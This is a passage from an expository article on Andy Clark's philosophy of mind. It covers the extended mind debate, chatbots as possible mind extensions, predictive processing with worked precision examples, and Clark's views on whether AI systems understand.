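The objection Chalmers takes most seriously is that the world affects the mind through perception and the mind affects the world through action, so whatever lies beyond perception and action is outside the mind. On this view, Otto's notebook is not part of his mind because he has to see the page to get the address, whereas Inga just remembers it. The philosopher Philip Pettit raised a version of this objection when Chalmers first presented the paper, in Florence in August 1995.

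In the paper, Clark and Chalmers replied that if Otto and the notebook form one system, information passing between them is not perception. They also pointed to the robot in *The Terminator*, whose memories appear as text in its field of vision but are surely still memories. Chalmers later admitted that the first reply was a stretch, since Otto obviously sees the notebook. He now prefers to say that perception is involved but makes no important difference to how the belief explains Otto's behaviour.

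Chalmers himself points out an exception to this. We explain Otto's walk by saying he had a belief about the address, but we explain his reaching for the notebook by saying he lacked that belief. Chalmers compares this to the Necker cube, a line drawing that seems to flip between two positions, and suggests that the right description depends on what we want to explain. That is plausible, but weaker than the original claim that Otto had the belief all along.

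Chalmers also came to think that he and Clark had stated their thesis badly. Fodor, reviewing *Supersizing the Mind* for the London Review of Books, defended the ordinary boundary between mind and world. Clark replied with the case of Diva, who loses the ability to do division after minor brain damage and regains it when doctors connect her brain to an external silicon circuit. He said that anyone who accepted this case had accepted the key principle of his book. But as Katalin Farkas pointed out, if accepting such cases is enough, the original thesis is too weak to be interesting. Chalmers joked that it would be like the United States declaring victory in Vietnam and going home to count Adams, Aizawa and Rupert as supporters because they all accept cases like Diva's.

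He therefore proposed a stronger thesis: things outside the body can be part of a person's mind because the person senses and acts on them. This thesis includes Otto and the Tetris player but leaves out Diva, whose circuit connects directly to her brain. Clark accepted the new wording in his interview with Marshall and called the route through perception "a feature not a bug". The restatement does not answer Pettit's objection, but it clarifies what the two sides disagree about.

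Kirsh, whose Tetris research had helped start the argument, proposed a different limit in the critics' volume. He thinks real cognitive extension happens, but only briefly. On that view, the Tetris player is a better example than Otto, whose notebook is supposed to hold his beliefs even while it is closed.

### Extended consciousness

Neither Clark nor Chalmers originally claimed that conscious experience extends beyond the body. Otto and Twin Otto can have identical brains but different beliefs, but Chalmers could not construct a convincing story in which such twins had different experiences. In 2008 he suggested that consciousness needs faster and fuller access to information than our links with the outside world provide. Clark developed the idea in 2009.

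Vold objected in *The Parity Argument for Extended Consciousness* that foreseeable advances in technology would undermine this reason. Chalmers came to agree that it was the wrong reason, since vision already carries an enormous amount of information. He now thinks that consciousness requires direct access, without perception in between. Clark told Marshall that emotions that are not conscious can extend, and that he would probably have to accept extended consciousness as well, but that he was "still on the fence".

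### Chatbots

Clark wrote about chatbots in 2025 in "Extending Minds with Generative AI", an article in *Nature Communications*. In *ChatGPT, extended*, published the same year, Paul Smart, Robert Clowes and Clark ask whether a chatbot can itself have an extended mind. They built a chatbot called "Digital Andy" from 58 of Clark's publications, almost a million words. When a user asks a question, a program finds the passages closest to it in meaning and sends them, with the question, to GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model. Without the passages, the model did not recognise Clark's term "wideware" and answered "Who is Otto?" with a remark about the name's Germanic origins. With them, it answered both questions correctly.

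Digital Andy resembles Otto, with Clark's works as its notebook, but Smart and colleagues found two differences. The model answered some questions well when they only told it to impersonate Clark, so it must have learned part of the material in training. They did not think this mattered much, because a person who can do a sum in their head may still use paper. The more serious difference was that Otto decides to open his notebook, whereas a separate program did the searching for Digital Andy. They concluded that Digital Andy was not an extended system, but noted that this was Smart's view and that not all of them agreed. The objection does not apply to newer systems in which the model itself determines when to search.

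Clark expects that chatbots will routinely extend the minds of their users. In an interview that Downes quotes, he says this will happen with "more personalized A.I.", provided the outside information is properly integrated with what the brain knows.

A general-purpose chatbot can meet the first two of Otto's conditions, since some people consult one all day and it answers in seconds. Some also trust it automatically, though the warning in *Taking iPhone Seriously* applies with more force to a system that can produce fluent falsehoods. It usually fails the fourth condition, because the user has not accepted the answer before. The user also doesn't know in advance what the answer will be, and it may be different tomorrow. It would be odd to say that the user already believed an answer that didn't exist yet. A chatbot that retrieves the user's own saved notes comes much closer to meeting the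 conditions, and for someone like Patrick Jones it could serve the same purpose as the notebook.

Chatbots also do work that no notebook does, such as drafting an argument. The Tetris case is a closer comparison for this work. If the drafting took place in the user's head, we would call it thinking, so by the parity principle it is thinking when the chatbot does it. But the principle leaves open whose thinking it is. The Tetris player still decides where each block goes, while a student can hand in an essay without making any of the decisions in it. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2025), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, coined "midtended" for creative work that falls between what a person intends and what an outside process contributes. *The extended hollowed mind*, a paper on education from December 2025, warns that the ability that makes a chatbot a powerful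 extension of the mind also lets students skip the effort through which they would learn to reason.

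## Predictive processing and the work with Karl Friston

The circuit that Clark studied with Rick Grush in the 1990s predicts the signals from one moving arm. Clark later came to think that much of the brain works this way. He argued for this in *Whatever next?* (2013), an article in a journal that prints other researchers' responses alongside its main papers. *Surfing Uncertainty* (2016) connects the theory with his work on the body. *The Experience Machine* (2023), for general readers, applies it to pain, placebos and mental illness.

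Clark adopted predictive processing from others. In 1999 Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard had described a neural network for images in which higher layers predicted the activity of lower ones, and the neuroscientist Karl Friston, of University College London, went on to build a general theory of the brain around prediction. The theory attracted Clark because it offered a chance to unify his own work. As Colombo and colleagues point out, he had portrayed the embodied mind as a "rag bag of tricks", and he now thought that a few principles might explain them all.

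### Predictions, errors and precision

According to predictive processing, the brain has a generative model, its stored knowledge of how causes in the world produce its sensory signals. The model has many levels. When someone listens to a familiar song, a high level might represent the song, a lower one its words and the lowest the sounds. Each level predicts the activity of the level below. The prediction error, which is the difference between the predicted and received signals, passes upwards, and the higher level revises its estimate. In the podcast interview *Andy Clark on the Extended and Predictive Mind* (Carroll, 2023), Clark compared this to video compression, which saves space by storing only what changes from one frame to the next.

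How far the brain revises a guess depends on precision, the estimated reliability of a signal or prediction (the inverse of its variance). With one prediction and one signal, the rule is:

new estimate = prediction + [sensory precision ÷ (sensory precision + prior precision)] × error

"Prior precision" is the precision of the prediction. Suppose a woman enters a room that she expects to be at 20°C, and her skin signals 26°C, so the error is 6°C. If the prior precision is 1 and the sensory precision is 3, the new estimate is 20 + ¾ × 6 = 24.5°C. If the two precisions are swapped, it is 20 + ¼ × 6 = 21.5°C. The same signal from her skin therefore leads her to feel the room as warm in the first case and mild in the second.

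Clark explains attention as a change in these weights. An experienced driver attends to the places that traffic usually comes from, and may look straight at a cyclist coming from somewhere else without seeing them. In the hollow mask illusion, the inside of a mask looks like an ordinary face because the expectation that faces stick out outweighs the visual evidence. Autistic people are slightly less susceptible to the illusion, which Clark attributes to their brains giving sensory evidence a little more weight.

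### Making a prediction come true

The woman in the warm room can also get rid of the error by changing the signal to fit the prediction. She can open a window and cool down until her skin signals 20.

Clark and Friston think the brain produces all bodily movement by predicting how the movement would feel. To reach for a can of Coke, the brain predicts what the arm would feel like if it were reaching. The arm is still at rest, so there is a prediction error, which the muscles remove by moving the arm. But the brain also receives accurate signals that the arm is not moving. If it gave them much weight, it would correct the prediction instead, and the arm would stay still. Some researchers say the brain has to lie to itself. Clark prefers to call it "targeted disattention", because the brain only has to give those signals less weight for a moment.

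### Friston's principle and Clark's theory

The account of action comes from Friston, who sees action and perception as two ways of reducing the same mismatch. He calls this view "active inference" and derives it from his free energy principle, which applies to anything that keeps itself in existence. *Active inference goes to school*, a 2024 paper that Clark co-wrote, uses the example of body temperature. A human body has to stay close to 37°C, so in a broad sense it "expects" that temperature.

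Friston measures how unexpected a signal is by its surprise, the negative logarithm of the probability that the generative model gives it. An organism can't usually calculate this directly. It can reduce a related quantity:

free energy = surprise + the gap between its current estimate and the best estimate its model allows

The gap is never negative, so free energy is never lower than surprise. Perception reduces free energy by closing the gap, and action reduces it by bringing about less surprising signals. In the room example, if both kinds of error follow a bell curve, finding the estimate with the lowest free energy means squaring each error, multiplying it by its precision and making the total as small as possible:

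| Estimate | Distance from prediction, squared × 1 | Distance from signal, squared × 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 108 | 108 |
| 24.5 | 20.25 | 6.75 | 27 |
| 26 | 36 | 0 | 36 |

The total is lowest at an estimate of 24.5, which is also what the update rule gave. If the woman opens the window and the signal falls to 20, an estimate of 20 brings the total to zero.

Clark told Carroll that Friston takes the "high road", starting from what a living system must do to last, while he himself takes the "low road", starting from evidence about perception and movement. In *A tale of two densities*, Friston and two co-authors complain that other writers have confused active inference with predictive processing. Friston regards the free energy principle as mathematics that no experiment could refute, whereas Clark's claim about how brains compute could turn out to be false.

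Clark and Friston also disagree about what a model is. Clark had used the phrase "desert landscape" for a version of Friston's theory that contains only expectations, with no goals or rewards. Friston responded in "Beyond the Desert Landscape", his chapter for *Andy Clark and His Critics*. According to Colombo and colleagues, he recommends a view on which organisms need not always have models of their surroundings, because they are such models just by existing. A fish's body, for instance, reflects the water it lives in. Clark thinks brains also contain models that they learn and use. His position seems better suited to the "representation-hungry" tasks he had described in the 1990s, such as planning next year's holiday, since the shape of a person's body may reflect gravity and climate but not future events.

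### The dark room

One objection to predictive processing is that if brains minimize prediction error, people should look for a dark, silent room and stay there. Thornton, Friston and Clark discussed this objection in 2012 as a conversation between an information theorist, a physicist and a philosopher. They answered that surprise depends on the creature. An animal that evolved in caves may find a dark room unsurprising, but human beings expect food, warmth and a changing scene, so a room without them becomes more surprising the longer they stay.

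The psychologists Zekun Sun and Chaz Firestone objected in 2020 that if a theorist can add an expectation to match whatever people want, the theory no longer explains why they want it. The objection is strong, because "she expects to eat" adds little to "she wants to eat" unless there is separate evidence of the expectation. *Controlled optimism* (Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, 2020) is a two-page letter replying to Sun and Firestone.

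Clark has such evidence for some bodily needs. He told Carroll that a drink relieves thirst at once, although the water has no effect on the body for about 20 minutes, so the relief must be a prediction. He also argued that a brain rewarded for reducing error will look for errors it can reduce, which is why people dislike boring rooms even when they have enough to eat. He cited work by the neuroscientist Rosalyn Moran comparing artificial learners. Those driven only by reward often solved a problem faster but stuck with the first method that worked, while those driven by prediction kept exploring and learned more about their environment. Researchers can measure this difference, so it is a better answer than adding another expectation.

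### Is the brain sealed off from the world?

The philosopher Jakob Hohwy accepts predictive processing but thinks it undermines Clark's earlier work. A brain can check its guess about a tree only against more sensory signals, never against the tree itself. Hohwy concludes that a boundary separates the mind from the hidden causes it infers, and he puts that boundary at the edge of the nervous system. On this view, Otto's notebook and even his hands are hidden causes that his brain has to infer, so they are not part of his mind.

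Clark replied that a brain can reduce error without building a complete inner copy of the world. A baseball player can catch a high ball by running so that the ball seems to stay still in the sky. The brain doesn't have to calculate where the ball will land, because the running keeps the error small until the player is in the right place. Clark also told Carroll that predictive brains are "location neutral". A brain that needs an address looks for the most reliable way to reduce its uncertainty, whether that is memory or a notebook.

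In the critics' volume, Hohwy argued that predictive processing needs too much inner representation to fit Clark's picture of a mind so open to the world. Clark partly conceded this, telling Marshall that "lazy brains" use rich models of the world to estimate when a less demanding method that relies on the body or on tools will do. But a rich inner model need not cut the mind off from the world. Hohwy is right that everything we learn about the world reaches us through the senses, but this is true on almost any theory of perception and does not settle where the mind ends. One can use his mathematics to draw a boundary around a single cell, a brain, or a person with a notebook.

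Clark's slogan that perception is "controlled hallucination" can obscure perception's contact with the world. In *Perception As Controlled Hallucination* (2019), he said that perception depends mostly on expectations, which the senses correct. He suggested that it might be better to call hallucination "uncontrolled perception", which treats contact with the world as the normal case. He still thought so in 2023, but he found "uncontrolled perception" clumsy and left it out of *The Experience Machine*.

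### Evidence from the brain

Clark often cites two facts about the brain in support of the theory. Connections running down from higher areas outnumber those running up, by at least four to one on his figures, and neurons respond less to sights and sounds that the brain expects.

In 2020 Kevin Walsh, David McGovern, Clark and Redmond O'Connell reviewed recordings from human and animal brains. They found many results that fit predictive processing but few that rule out competing theories. Experimenters often make a stimulus predictable by repeating it, but neurons also respond less to repeated stimuli simply because they adapt. Attention can have similar effects. The theory also requires separate groups of neurons to carry predictions and errors, and evidence for these groups was still limited.

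A newer experiment by Jacob Westerberg and colleagues (2024) separated the effects of prediction from those of repetition. They repeatedly showed mice and monkeys three identical images followed by a different one. The animals could learn to expect the change, so the real surprise was a fourth identical image. But the early visual areas still responded strongly to the expected change and hardly at all to the unexpected repetition. Signs of real surprise appeared mainly in higher areas. This counts against the simple version of the theory, in which errors start at the lowest levels and travel up, but not against the broader idea that the brain makes predictions.

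Friston's account of consciousness is even harder to test. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* states that becoming conscious of a stimulus without any active inference would count against the account. But active inference is defined so broadly that it may be impossible to remove all of it without making the person unconscious. The paper therefore also derives a weaker prediction, that changes in what a person sees will be slower when there is less active inference.

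### XSPECT and conscious experience

Clark studied consciousness in XSPECT, a project that the European Research Council funded with an Advanced Grant from 2017 to 2021. The project had three parts. One dealt with how the actions a person is preparing affect what they experience, and another with predictions about the body's internal states, such as heart rate. The third was about self-awareness, which Clark's team thought arises when people appear in their own predictive models. According to the final report on CORDIS, the team published 46 papers and gave 150 talks.

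In one XSPECT paper, "Bayesing Qualia" (2019), Clark, Friston and the philosopher Sam Wilkinson addressed Chalmers's question of why people say that consciousness is so puzzling, whether or not it really is. They answered that the brain infers the redness of an apple, just as it infers that there is an apple. However, it is unusually certain of the redness, and stays certain even when it doubts that the apple is real. People therefore come to think of redness as something given directly in experience and separate from the physical world. This is a plausible explanation of why people find dualism attractive, but it leaves open why there is any experience of red at all, unless one accepts that nothing remains to explain.

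The final report says the team "showed" that much of the feel of experience may come from predictions about the body. Most of the publications it lists are theoretical, so "argued" would be more accurate. The report also mentions that the team was still writing up an experiment in which prediction unexpectedly had opposite effects at the centre and the edge of vision.

### XSCAPE and the painted vases

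XSPECT's work on culture led to XSCAPE, a project on how human-made objects shape attention and thought. Clark leads it with the archaeologists Felipe Criado-Boado and Johannes Müller and the neuroscientist Luis Martínez. The University of Sussex's *XSCAPE Material Minds Project* puts XSCAPE's budget at €10 million, including €1.7 million for Sussex, and lists 41 planned case studies, from hunter-gatherers in the Amazon to people in European cities.

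Just before the project began, a group that included all four of its leaders tested the method in a simulation, described in *The Acquisition of Culturally Patterned Attention Styles Under Active Inference* (Constant, Tschantz and colleagues, 2021). An artificial agent looked at a vase on a grid of 900 squares, seeing only nine at a time, and preferred squares with paint on them. Over 100 moves, it learned which motif tended to follow which. The four vases ranged from one with a plain horizontal line to one that also had diagonal and vertical strokes. The agent's gaze moved up and down more on the more complex vases, as Criado-Boado had already found with human viewers. This is not very surprising, since the complex vases had more paint above and below the line.

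The team then gave the agent a new task, matching 100 cut-outs to their shapes without being told whether it was right. It did better after training on the more complex vases. The researchers suggest that the agent learns looser expectations about what comes next from varied decoration, which leaves it more open to new shapes. But they did not test an agent that had seen no vases, so it is unclear whether the complex vases helped or the simple ones did harm. They also did not test whether people improve in the same way.

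The latest progress report, CORDIS's *Material Minds*, covers the project up to October 2024. By then the project had hired more than 15 people, opened a 140-square-metre laboratory in Santiago de Compostela and begun its first experiments. The report says preliminary results "seem to confirm" the pilot study but gives no figures.

### Whether AI systems understand

A language model also learns a generative model and makes predictions, but Clark doesn't credit it with a mind like ours. In *What Generative AI Reveals About the Human Mind* (Clark, 2024), an essay for *Time*, he accepts that text gives such a model a real view of the world, but says that the model gets only a "verbal fossil trail" of what people do. Clark often sees his cat and his furniture together, for example, though neither causes the other. But when he treads on the cat's tail, it wails and scratches him, and he learns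 what causes what. He compares a language model to someone who has a library of all past experiments but can't carry out a new one.

In *Generating meaning* (2024), Pezzulo, Parr, Clark, Friston and colleagues called such systems "passive AI". They argued that living things constantly test their models by acting, and that this is essential to genuine understanding. Clark put it differently when he told Marshall that a camera does not understand what it records, but that one that had to re-create its image from stored knowledge would be "a whole new ball game". Image generators already do something similar, so his case against today's AI depends on the further claim that understanding requires action.

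That requirement is much less of an obstacle now that models work as agents. A coding agent changes a program, runs it, reads the error message and tries again. Developers also train models on such attempts, so the results of a model's actions can change its weights. Clark wrote in January 2024 that AI systems had "no practical abilities to intervene on the world", which is no longer true. He foresaw the change, and said that AI systems that closed the loop between action and its effects would begin to get the kind of grip on the world that people have. *Predictive Minds* (2023) had already questioned the assumption that language models are passive and explored how they might come to resemble active inference agents.

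Clark could still say that a coding agent learns by acting only on files and websites, and knows about cats from text and pictures. He could add that a baby acts before it learns to talk, whereas a language model starts with words. He told Carroll that a language model is the wrong place to start, but admitted that putting one in a good enough robot might be like giving a baby "a super head start". By his own argument, an agent that tests its programs can understand programming, even if its understanding of cats is second-hand. This is consistent with *Machine understanding*, in which Chen, Grimm and colleagues write that language models appear to have "some understanding" of language.

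Clark also stresses that some human predictions keep the person alive, whereas a language model has no thirst to anticipate. This difference seems more relevant to feeling than to understanding, since a machine could learn that cats scratch without ever being thirsty. If XSPECT was right to tie the feel of experience to predictions about the body, there is reason to doubt that today's models feel anything. Clark does not rule out feeling in future machines. When Marshall asked whether the Terminator might have feelings, Clark said yes, and added that knowing you have feelings is another matter. In the *Time* essay he set consciousness aside as "currently intractable", but wrote that nothing obviously prevents AI systems from one day predicting and protecting their own existence.

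### Prinz's suggestion

Jesse Prinz suggests that readers use each of Clark's frameworks to try out a way of seeing themselves in "Ways of Mindmaking", a chapter for the critics' volume. He asks whether any single account of thinking could be adequate, and regards Clark's work as partly an art. Clark told Marshall that people might learn something about themselves by "fully inhabiting each picture". But Clark has not given up on a single account. He called his replies in the same volume a search for the "Embodied, Extended, Enactive, Predictive" mind, and hoped they would add up to "a single, not wildly inconsistent, narrative".
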